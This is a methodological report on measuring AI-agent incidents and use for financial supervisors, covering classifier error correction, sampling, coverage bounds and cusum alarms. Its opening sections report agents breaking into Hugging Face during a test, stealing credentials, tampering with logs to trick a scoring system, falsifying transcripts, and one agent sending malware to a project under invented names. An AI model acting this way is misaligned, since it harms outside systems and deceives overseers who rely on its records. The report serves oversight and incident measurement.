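| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | A scan of the internal network | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, after a service failed | An unauthorised account and changed settings | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed tests on 7 July |
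| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Security alerts that a language model had sorted | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual requests involving internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Matching stolen credentials | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it within about five days of its start. OpenAI connected it with its own agents nine days after it started, which was 23 days after the alert of 27 June and about eight weeks after the first observation in late May. The May activity may have contributed to the break-in, because the agents that found a new way to exchange messages in July had trained while earlier agents were already exchanging messages. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals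 could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The first alert led OpenAI staff to the right internal test, but they did not recognise how serious the activity was. The time until the first alert would therefore make the company's response look much faster than it was. A supervisor assessing a bank's monitoring should ask what staff did after past alerts and who had the authority to stop an agent.

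Neither company could have explained the incident alone. Hugging Face had a record of the break-in but did not know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI knew about suspicious agents but not that they had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the connection emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them.

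If nobody had compared the credentials the agents used, the two companies might have taken much longer to work this out. Banks and AI companies could agree in advance on a contact point and a safe way to compare stolen credentials, internet addresses and times. This would help identify an agent's operator even when the victim cannot identify the model.

The investigators also had to be careful about which records they trusted. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's statement that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside service. Greenblatt (2026), one of the independent investigators, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick the test's scoring system. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators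 examined were falsified. Investigators can use an agent's own record to find out what it was trying to do, but they should check its actions against network and account logs that the agent cannot change.

For the independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, with Greenblatt on contract from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), a period that includes the break-in but none of the warnings in May, June and early July. The review is therefore much better evidence on what the agents did than on why OpenAI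 took so long to notice.

An Australian case took longer to become public. The Business Times reports that in September, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June. The disclosure came two to four months after the breach, though someone may have noticed the breach much sooner. Anyone who counted incidents in July would have missed this case. An incident register should have separate dates for the first action, the first alert, the identification of an agent, notification of the victim, and public disclosure.

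Sometimes a person notices a problem before any alarm goes off. Willison documents a case in which an agent proposed malicious code to an outside software project and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. Someone recognised the code as malware and warned the others not to accept it.

These incidents do not show how often agents in ordinary use break into other systems, because OpenAI ran its agents without the safeguards in its products, and one of the models was a research prototype it did not plan to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT. This is the company's own result from the same kind of test, so it does not establish the rate among customers.

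### From published cases to prevalence

The published cases show that agents have taken part in real attacks, including attacks on banks, but not what share of attacks involve agents or whether that share is growing.

Adding up providers' reports would not solve this, because each provider sees only the use of its own models. If three providers each reported the South Korean campaign, the total would count it three times. The total would miss the campaign if the attacker had run only open-weight models on private computers. Security companies also have a partial view, because they mostly investigate their own clients and the attackers they already follow.

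Publication is also selective, because companies are more likely to write about an attack that is new, successful or well documented than about an agent that tried a few passwords and failed. They also have commercial reasons to publish, since a report on a dangerous attack can advertise a security product or show that a model provider is vigilant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 incidents in which large developers' agents did things that users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. These cases are useful to study, but the list can't be used to calculate an incident rate because it doesn't count how often agents were used. It also includes events that harmed nobody outside the company.

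Uncertain attribution can make the count of attacks involving agents too high or too low. Investigators may credit an agent with work that a person did using an agent's tools, or miss an agent because its commands look like a script's. Speed is weak evidence of an agent because scripts are fast too. A record of the model choosing its next step is much stronger evidence, but victims rarely have one. Investigators should therefore report whether they based their conclusion on the agent's own records, on behaviour seen from outside, or on the attacker's choice of tool.

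Better detection can also make incidents seem to be increasing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched millions of records of past training and test runs with improved methods for finding similar behaviour. If other companies do the same, many incidents from early 2026 could come to light in 2027. Counting them by publication date would show a surge in 2027, so the count should use the date of the first action in each incident. An observer could also apply the new method to a sample of older records to estimate how many incidents the old method had missed.

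A supervisor could get a much better estimate by choosing the cases itself. Suppose it takes a random sample of 60 intrusions that banks have already investigated and asks the same experts to look for the same signs of an agent in each. They find an agent in 6 cases, rule one out in 24, and cannot tell in 30. The share of sampled intrusions that involved an agent is then between 10% and 60%. This range is wide, but a collection of published reports cannot provide even that. The sample would also show the supervisor that it should start with the records that would have settled the 30 unclear cases.

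## Correcting for error, gaps and test activity

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible is the share that Claude labelled irreversible. To estimate the true share, an analyst needs two error rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of irreversible calls that Claude flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other calls that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share, q, combines the irreversible calls that Claude caught with the reversible ones it flagged by mistake. If p is the true share, then

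q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for labels from language models:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

### When most flags are false

The table applies the correction to a flagged share of 0.8%. The error rates are illustrative and are not Anthropic's. Sensitivity is 0.90 throughout.

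| Specificity | Corrected share | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89% | None |
| 0.999 | 0.78% | 12% |
| 0.995 | 0.34% | 62% |
| 0.992 | 0% | All |
| 0.99 | −0.22% | Impossible |

At a specificity of 0.995, roughly six in ten flags are false, so about 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 flagged calls in Anthropic's sample would be reversible.

At a specificity of 0.99, the formula gives a negative number. A classifier with that specificity would flag 1% of calls even if none were irreversible, which is more than the 0.8% actually flagged. The true share could therefore be zero, but the analyst has not shown that it is. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 in the 0.995 row only raises the corrected share from 0.34% to 0.43%.

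Error rates that badly distort the estimated share of a rare category can have little effect on that of a common one. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, based on 200 checked skills. The correction raised the share of skills with security vulnerabilities only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If only 0.8% of skills had been flagged, the same correction would have given an impossible share of −6.5%. The correction can still be large for a common category. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), it reduced the share of police incident logs with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%.

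Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures rare violations of its rules every day. They correct the measured share once the false-positive rate (1 − Sp) reaches about a tenth of it. By that rule, an analyst could leave the 0.8% uncorrected only if specificity were above 99.92%.

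### How many labels people need to check

People have to check a sample of labels to measure the error rates, which adds uncertainty. If we leave out Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the standard error of the corrected share is

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of calls the model labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of reversible and irreversible calls that people checked. If people checked 1,000 reversible and 100 irreversible calls, and the specificity was 0.995, the 95% range for the true share would be zero to 0.82%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so having the model label another million calls would hardly narrow the range. Checking 10,000 reversible calls would narrow it to between 0.18% and 0.49%.

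Even this range is too narrow, because calls from the same customer tend to resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers, instead of single comparisons within them, and recalculating the result. An analyst could likewise resample customers, keeping each customer's calls together.

Narrowing the pool before classifying anything often reduces the work. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, applies the correction only to reports that passed a first filter, 78% of which were real cases. A provider could set aside calls to tools that only read data, but people would still need to check a random sample of those calls. If they found nothing irreversible among 1,000, up to about 0.3% of the calls set aside could still be irreversible,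 which is nearly as large as the estimate itself.

### Error rates from the wrong traffic

For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect its customers' records by hand, so it checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. Error rates measured on an AI company's own work may not apply to a bank's payment agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates measured in one setting can cause large errors when used in another. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, so any mistake in the rates has a larger effect when the classifier is weak. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

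The same could happen when comparing finance with cybersecurity. Suppose a classifier flags 3% of finance calls and 2% of security calls, with a sensitivity of 0.90 in both fields. If its specificity is 0.98 in finance and 0.995 in security, the true shares are 1.1% and 1.7%. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 0.99 in both fields would get 2.2% for finance and 1.1% for security, and would wrongly send inspectors to finance first.

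High overall agreement with people does not rule this out. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language-model labels for online conversations, found that agreement did not show where the errors fell and that correcting for measured error rates did not repair the results. A supervisor should therefore ask for separate checks of finance and security calls and, within each field, of calls with and without human approval.

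Another correction uses a random sample of the same traffic, checked by people, instead of sensitivity and specificity. The analyst subtracts the model's rate in the sample from the rate people found, then adds the difference to the model's rate for all traffic. If the model flags 0.82% of 10,000 sampled calls and people find 0.35%, the difference is −0.47 percentage points, and the estimate falls from 0.80% to 0.33%. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, was more stable than the formula based on those measures when the classifier was weak.

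Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it still works if the proportion of irreversible calls differs between the checked sample and the traffic as a whole. But it requires the error rates to be the same in both, which is doubtful for finance. Fresh checks on finance traffic are safer, and they don't have to be a simple random sample. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that only requires every record to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Neither method is guaranteed to do better than checking more records by hand, and *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that there is no formula for deciding when it does.

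### Uses too rare for the sample

Even a perfect classifier can only label the calls it receives. If one call in a million belongs to a particular use, the chance that a random sample of 998,481 calls will miss that use is (1 − 0.000001)^998,481, or about 37%. If the sample contains no such call, the true rate could still be about three per million, which is 3,000 calls a month for a provider that handles a billion.

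Suppressing small groups also hides rare uses. If a provider publishes only groups with at least ten sampled calls, a use that makes up five calls per million would appear in the results only about 3% of the time.

A zero is even less informative when the classifier has low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, found that a language model used as a judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, human checks are needed to put a limit on the true rate. It also warns that a judge's success at finding types of failure does not show what share of individual failures it catches. A supervisor correcting a count of payments therefore needs the judge's sensitivity for individual payments.

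Stratified sampling makes rare uses easier to find. The analyst divides the traffic into groups and samples more heavily from those where the use is likely. Suppose a provider has 100 million calls, 5 million of them from finance and security customers, and can label one million. It labels 500,000 from each side and finds these unapproved payments:

| Group | All calls | Calls labelled | Each labelled call represents | Payments found | Estimated total |
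|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and security | 5 million | 500,000 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Everything else | 95 million | 500,000 | 190 | 2 | 380 |

The sample contains 62 payments per million calls, much higher than the rate in all traffic, because the provider deliberately looked where payments were likely. Weighting each payment by the number of calls it represents gives a total of 980 payments, or about 10 per million calls. A simple random sample of the same size would have contained only about ten payments.

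Two calls from the second group account for nearly 40% of the estimate. But the provider cannot leave that group out, because an agent at a software company might also pay suppliers, and every call needs some chance of selection.

Pinterest's system uses the same principle, with a risk score to decide which content to sample more heavily. Over a year, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. The score only affects the chance of selection, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, a badly outdated score widened the range by 63% but left the average almost unchanged. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favors risky items more strongly, made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-risk items then represented a huge part of the total. These are Pinterest's own results and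 concern images and videos, but the statistics work the same way for tool calls.

### Tests that look like deployment

Developers try to make tests realistic, so a test of a payment agent often uses the same instructions and tools as the live version. In paper trading, where an agent trades with pretend money at real prices, an order to buy 100 shares can look the same as a live order except for the account. Anthropic's labels for risk, autonomy and human involvement do not distinguish live use from evaluations. Automated tests can also repeat one scenario thousands of times, so a single developer may produce more apparent payments than several banks.

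Several clues could help separate the two, but each can mislead.

| Clue | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A practice server or a test key | The bank or broker, and sometimes the model provider | The tool may hide the address and key from the model |
| The same task repeated with small changes | The model provider | Routine invoice runs are repetitive too |
| Invented names or text from a known test | The model provider | Careful testers copy real records |
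| A label from the customer saying "test" | The model provider | Customers may forget it, or use it to avoid scrutiny |
| A settled payment or completed trade | The bank, broker or blockchain | A live order may fail and leave no such record |

The last clue is the strongest evidence of live use, but the model provider usually cannot see it. A supervisor could ask a few banks to match a sample of tool calls with their payment records. This would also show how often the provider's other clues are wrong.

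Until then, an analyst should put unclear cases in a separate group. Suppose 3,350 sampled calls really are irreversible, of which 900 are clearly live, 1,400 are clearly tests and 1,050 could be either. The number of live irreversible calls is then between 900 and 1,950, or 0.09% to 0.20% of the whole sample. The analyst should also remove tests from the denominator. If tests make up a fifth of all sampled calls, the range becomes 0.11% to 0.24%.

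Tests can do real damage, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. An analyst who excludes tests from a count of deployed agents should therefore still count any that cause damage as incidents.

### Stating bounds for what nobody can see

Every source so far leaves out some agents, such as those that use a bank's private tools, an open-weight model on the bank's own computers, or a provider that shares no data. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that a source captures. If a provider finds 400 payment agents and its coverage is between 20% and 50%, the total is between 800 and 2,000. Reporting only a middle figure would hide that the coverage is a guess.

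Dividing by coverage also assumes that the unseen part resembles the rest. Stein could match only a fifth of MCP servers to download counts, but multiplying the downloads by five would probably give far too high a total, since many of the unmatched servers may be little used. An incomplete count is also not always a lower bound. Download counts miss many users, but they can still overstate use because they include repeated installations.

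Bounds are easiest to defend when the analyst starts with no assumptions and adds them one at a time. Suppose a supervisor oversees 60 banks and has good data on 40, of which 10 have an agent that can make payments without approval.

| Assumption about the other 20 banks | Share of all 60 banks |
|---|---|
| None | 17% to 50% |
| They are at most twice as likely to have one | 17% to 33% |
| They are equally likely to have one | 25% |

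Readers who reject an assumption can use the row above it. The table also shows how more data would narrow the range without any assumptions. If the supervisor visits 10 of the missing banks and finds 3 with such an agent, that range shrinks to between 22% and 38%.

### Combining sources

Agreement between two sources is good evidence when their errors would have different causes. If a bank's inventory lists 12 payment agents and its payment records contain transfers from 12 agent accounts, the number is probably right, because an agent left out of the inventory would still appear in the payment records.

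Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would be if their errors were independent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that different models often make highly correlated errors. For example, both might label a simulated trade as live because nothing in its text indicates that it was simulated.

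Sources can also share a bias when they observe similar users. In Stein's comparison of studies, computer and mathematical work accounts for 92% of MCP downloads, 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter and 52% of use through Anthropic's API. All three sources are built mainly for developers. The figure is 30% for Perplexity's Comet browser, which anyone can use without programming. Computer work may well be the largest use of agents, but the three developer sources do not show that it makes up more than half of all use.

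Capture-recapture, a method used to count wild animals, can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many agents are on neither. Suppose one list has 60 agents, another has 50, and 30 are on both. The second list then contains half of the agents on the first. If it also contains half of all agents, there are 100 in total (60 × 50 / 30), of which 20 are on neither list. The calculation is valid only if being on one list does not make an agent more or less likely to be on the other, and neither list contains mistakes.

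Capture-recapture can give a badly misleading estimate, as Stein's check of AI-assisted servers shows. Among 197 projects, an AI-text detector flagged 85 and a search for traces of coding agents flagged 55, with 24 flagged by both. Capture-recapture would estimate that 85 × 55 / 24, or about 195, of the projects were AI-assisted, which is almost all of them. But two unrelated methods would also share about 24 flags by chance. The overlap is therefore just as consistent with the methods detecting different things, in which case the estimate of 195 is meaningless.

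Lists of agents are more likely to have the opposite problem. Large banks attract press coverage, answer surveys and buy well-known products, so their agents tend to appear on every list. Suppose there are 100 payment agents, 40 of them prominent and 60 obscure, and each of two lists independently catches 75% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 36 agents, and about 23 are on both. The method gives a total of about 56, so it misses nearly half of the agents, most of them obscure. Adding a third list that also favours prominent agents would not solve this. Analysing large and small banks separately would help, but only if agents within each group were about equally easy to find.

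A supervisor that can inspect banks can measure a list's coverage directly. Suppose it inspects a few randomly chosen banks and finds 20 payment agents, 8 of which were already on a provider's list of 60. The list then covers about 40% of agents, which suggests 150 agents in total. Because the sample has only 20 agents, the coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts the total between about 94 and 314. The range would be wider still if most of the 20 agents came from one or two banks.

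## Detecting growth and shifts early

Stein's count of payment servers, which rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months, looks like evidence that agents are moving into payments. To compare this rise with other growth, an analyst can convert it into a doubling time:

doubling time = months × ln 2 / ln(last count / first count)

For payment servers, this gives a doubling time of about 2.6 months. But the number of all published tools rose from an estimated 4,888 (Stein's figure) to 177,436 over the same 13 months, doubling about every 2.5 months. Payment servers grew about as fast as published tools overall, so their rise alone does not show a shift towards payments. The difference between 2.6 and 2.5 months is too small to be meaningful, since the true doubling time for payment servers would be 2.8 months if the first count had missed 13 of them.

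### Shares and new entries

The comparison is flawed because one count is of servers and the other is of tools. In February 2026, payment servers were 8.1% of all 19,388 servers. Their share in January 2025 depends on how many tools the average server had then. With nine tools per server, roughly the 2026 average, the 4,888 tools would belong to about 543 servers, and payment servers would be 8.7% of the total. With six tools per server, the share would be only 5.8%. The share could therefore have fallen slightly or risen by about 40%. Stein recorded when each server was created, so an analyst with the dataset could settle this by counting servers in both months.

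A steady share would show that developers are not turning towards payments in particular, but there would still be over 30 times as many payment servers as before. A supervisor needs the count to decide how many staff to assign and the share to judge whether payments need more attention than other uses.

Cumulative totals show change poorly. If developers publish 100 payment servers a month for a year and then only 50 the next month, the total still rises, from 1,200 to 1,250. The total also includes projects that nobody maintains. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* classifies over half of MCP projects as low-value or abandoned.

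The share among new entries shows a shift much sooner than the overall share does. Suppose developers publish 2,000 servers in the month after Stein's data end, and 300 of them (15%) handle payments. That 15% is nearly twice the previous overall share of 8.1%, but the new servers raise the overall share to only 8.8%.

Monthly entries can also mislead if the analyst ignores general growth. In the summary for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein reports over 1,200 payment servers for January 2026, so developers may have added up to about 380 in February. Steady growth would produce a similar increase, because a count that doubles every 2.6 months grows by 31% a month, and 31% of 1,200 is about 370. An analyst who compared February only with the 13-month average of 118 could mistake it for a surge.

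Cumulative totals also make forecasts look too certain. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compared published estimates of how many people each patient infected. Uncertainty ranges were about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative case counts than in those that used new cases. According to *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, these ranges are too narrow because standard methods assume that the data points are independent, but each cumulative count contains all the earlier ones. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) warns that common modelling practices can cause large errors and hide them by understating uncertainty.

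### Changes that matter besides volume

Use can become riskier without any increase in the number of agents. The table lists the main changes to watch for.

| Change | What to track each month | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| From reading to acting | Share of new agents that have an action tool | One popular server that bundles many action tools |
| From approved to unapproved steps | Share of payments sent before a person saw them | A new default setting |
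| From small to large sums | Total value, and number of payments above a fixed sum | Bills that fall due once a year |
| From pilots to routine use | Number of agents whose trial ended in routine use | A bank relabelling its old trials |
| A few extreme uses | The longest or largest 0.1% of actions | A different mix of users |

When an average rises, the analyst should check whether people have moved to a different kind of work or the average has risen within each kind. Suppose 90% of an agent's payments are £50 orders for office supplies and 10% are £500 payments to contractors. If the contractors' share rises to 30%, the average payment nearly doubles, from £95 to £185, although the size of each kind of payment hasn't changed. The supervisor should then ask why the agent pays contractors more often. If each kind of payment had become larger, the supervisor should look at the spending limit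 instead.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show both kinds of change. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%. A move to more valuable kinds of work cannot explain all of this rise, because sessions spent building, operating and fixing software each rose in value by about a third or more. Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

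The extremes of an agent's use can change while typical use stays the same, as Anthropic found for the longest turns in Claude Code, but measuring them requires a lot of data. If a bank's agent sends 4,100 payments a quarter, only four are in the top 0.1%, so one unusual invoice could change the measurement.

New users can also hide a change at the extremes. If 10 of 1,000 agents send payments above £10,000 and firms then add 1,000 agents that pay only small bills, the share of agents sending large payments halves, although all ten still send them. A similar effect may have shortened Claude Code's longest turns when its user base doubled in early 2026. Analysts can avoid this by counting payments above a fixed sum and by following the same group of agents over time.

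### When a doubling proves nothing

Suppose a provider finds 10 unapproved payments in one sample of tool calls and 20 in an equally large sample a year later. If the true rate had not changed, each of the 30 payments would have been equally likely to fall in either sample. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would then be about 10% (a two-sided *p* of 0.10), so the increase is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

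Use may have changed despite this result, since the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about a tenth to a nearly fivefold rise. With 10 payments in the first sample, the second would need at least 23 for the rise to be significant at the 5% level. Larger samples would make a rise easier to detect. An increase from 20 to 40 payments, for example, has a *p*-value of about 0.01.

The provider should also report how many customers made the payments, because one new customer could have made all ten extra payments.

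### Adding up small rises

Comparing two samples wastes information when counts arrive every month. A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, can detect a slow rise by adding up how far each count exceeds its usual level. It starts with S = 0 and updates S each month:

S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k)

Here x is the month's count, the baseline is the average count expected without a change, and k is an allowance for small rises that the supervisor is willing to ignore. A common choice for k is half the increase the supervisor wants to detect. With a baseline of 10 unapproved payments and a k of 2.5, the chart is best at detecting a rise to about 15. Suppose the chart raises an alarm when S reaches 10, and the monthly counts are 12, 14, 15, 16 and 17.

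| Month | Count | Count − 12.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.5 | 12 |

The chart signals in the fifth month, although no single month's count reaches 19, the minimum needed to be significant at the 1% level. The highest count is 17, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high in 2.7% of months. Unlike a cumulative total, S falls when counts drop below 12.5, so an old surge does not stay on the chart forever.

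A fixed baseline of 10 works only if overall use is steady. If overall use doubles every few months, the chart would soon signal even if unapproved payments grew no faster than overall use. The baseline should then be the usual share of unapproved payments multiplied by the month's total financial calls. If that share is 1%, the baseline is 10 in a month with 1,000 calls and 20 in a month with 2,000. The supervisor should also raise k and the alarm level, because larger counts vary more by chance.

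### Delay against false alarms

A lower alarm level gives earlier warning but more false alarms. With an alarm level of 5, the chart above would have signalled one month earlier. If the true average stayed at 10 and counts varied only by chance, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every three years at that level and about once in 30 years at an alarm level of 10. A supervisor with twelve such charts would get a false alarm roughly every three months at the lower level and every two and a half years at the higher one.

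Disease surveillance involves the same trade-off between false alarms and detection. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* tested several methods on simulated outbreaks. For small, scattered outbreaks, reducing the false-alarm rate of one cusum method from about 5% to 1% lowered the share of outbreaks it detected from 96.9% to 75%. The average delay, which counts a missed outbreak as delayed for its full length, rose from 4.6 to 11.2 days. A more complex method still detected 93.8% at the lower false-alarm rate, so a better method can reduce false alarms without missing as many outbreaks.

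The allowance k has a similar effect. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* tested methods for detecting influenza from one hospital's records. When the researchers raised k from 0.5 to 1 in one method, days with false alarms fell from 230 to 78 out of 1,094, but the average detection delay grew from 0.5 to 5.5 days.

The best method can also depend on how many false alarms the supervisor accepts. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared a cusum with a set of simpler rules. The cusum usually took longer to detect outbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but was faster at 0.1%. A supervisor should therefore choose a method only after deciding how many false alarms it can handle.

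Combining detection methods is not necessarily better than using one. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* found that combinations, such as majority votes, were generally slightly slower than single methods. Because a fast false alarm is of little value, the researchers also adjusted for accuracy, and the combinations then did about as well as the cusum.

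These studies support the general trade-off, but the delays they report, measured in days, do not carry over to agents. Disease researchers can test a method on many outbreaks with known dates, whereas nobody has a comparable list of past expansions in agent use. Data on agents also arrive monthly or less often. If a provider takes two months to publish figures, a chart that signals on data from the fifth month gives warning in the seventh.

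### Changes that imitate growth

A new default setting can change overnight how thousands of people use agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began running in auto mode on 14 August 2026 unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In auto mode, a program checks each action instead of asking the user to approve it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on these plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

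This changes what agents do without a person's approval, but it does not show that users trust them more. A chart with only "approved" and "unapproved" steps would omit the new check, so it should have separate categories for steps approved by a person, steps checked only by a program, and unchecked steps.

The change did not reach everyone at once, which makes its effect easier to measure. Auto mode stayed optional at first for enterprise customers and people who use Claude through its API or cloud providers. If the share of unapproved steps rose from 30% to 60% on the Team plan but only from 30% to 33% among enterprise customers, the new default would probably explain most of the Team plan's rise. The comparison is imperfect because enterprise customers do different work, so the analyst should check that the two groups followed similar trends before August.

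New models can make a series overstate or understate growth. If a new model makes five tool calls to pay an invoice where the old one made three, tool calls rise by two thirds without any extra payments. A faster model can hide growth when use is measured by turn length. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, so it could shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes for the same work. Counts of completed payments are less sensitive to both problems.

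Changing a classifier can make counts rise even when the underlying activity hasn't. China widened its definition of a COVID-19 case on 12 February 2020, and *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases* reports that this added more than 15,000 cases in one day. Tsang, Wu and colleagues modelled such changes in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (2020). According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, the true epidemic may have been more than four times as large as the original definition suggested, and ignoring the changes can bias estimates of how fast the disease spread.

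When a provider changes its classifier, an analyst can separate real growth from the effect of the change by running the old and new classifiers on the same records. Suppose the old one flags 50 of 10,000 calls and the new one flags 75 of the same calls. If the new one flags 90 of 10,000 calls the next month, real growth is about 20% (from 75 to 90), not the 80% found by comparing 90 with the old classifier's 50. This works only if the provider keeps the old classifier and some old records. The provider should also repeat the comparison when the kinds of calls change.

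Even small revisions matter when an analyst combines publications. Action tools account for 27% of downloads at the start of the period in Stein's full study and 24% in the summary. An analyst who took the starting share from one and the final share from the other would calculate a difference that mixes real change with revision.

### Setting alarm levels in advance

The supervisor should write down the alarm levels before it sees the data. Otherwise, it could always find something to report, or explain away an inconvenient alarm by choosing another starting month. If it tests twelve unrelated indicators at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to rise when nothing has changed.

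A firm can start by deciding the smallest rise worth acting on, which determines k, and how many false alarms its staff have time to investigate. To set the alarm level, it can simulate many years of counts without a real change and raise the level until false alarms are rare enough. The simulation should include the extra variation that comes from single customers making many payments, or false alarms will be more common than planned.

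The baseline is the weakest part of a new monitor because it rests on only a few months of data. If the true average is 12 but a quiet period suggests 10, the chart above will raise a false alarm about every two years. *Early Detection of Meningitis Outbreaks* tested cusums on suspected cases in an Iranian province, with little baseline data. The highest sensitivity of any setting was only 52%, and the highest specificity, from a different setting, was 92%. A supervisor should therefore treat a quiet chart in the monitor's first year as weak evidence that nothing has changed.

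The written plan should also specify what will happen after a known break. When a provider changes a default, for example, the supervisor can mark the date, estimate a new baseline and restart the chart at zero. The supervisor should still report the size of the jump, because the restarted chart won't show it.

For some serious events, the supervisor should set the alarm level at one case rather than wait for a trend. For example, the first agent that can send £1 million without approval deserves attention even if no second one appears for years.

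### How far published tools lead wider use

Published tools give early warning only if wider use tends to follow. The Google Calendar server from December 2024 came about four months before Anthropic's own calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI's. In a second example from Stein, a Coinbase wallet server appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April, before the website announcement of an agent wallet in the middle of the year.

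These lead times depend on which events an observer compares. The August release let ChatGPT users connect their calendar in ordinary chats, but BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* quotes OpenAI as saying that some people already had it enabled for deep research, a separate feature. The lead would be shorter if measured to that earlier release. Observers also need separate dates for when an agent could read a calendar and when it could change one. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* page lists tools that create and delete events as well as tools that only read them, and a supervisor would care most about when the tools that change events arrived.

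In both examples, the later event is a product launch, which does not show that many people use the product. The evidence for payments is less encouraging so far. Payment servers were already multiplying in 2025, but the best public estimate in July 2026 was that agents were involved in only 0.4% of online purchases. Wide use may come later than it did for calendars, or not at all.

Two successes also do not show how often the warning is false. To find out, a researcher could list every new kind of tool that developers published in the first half of 2025, decide in advance what counts as wide use (for example, use by at least 5% of a provider's business customers in one month), and follow each one. If 30 of 200 kinds of tool reached this level within 18 months, a new kind of tool would have roughly a 15% chance of doing so. The median lead among those 30 would underestimate the median for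 all tools that eventually reach wide use, because it would leave out the slower ones.

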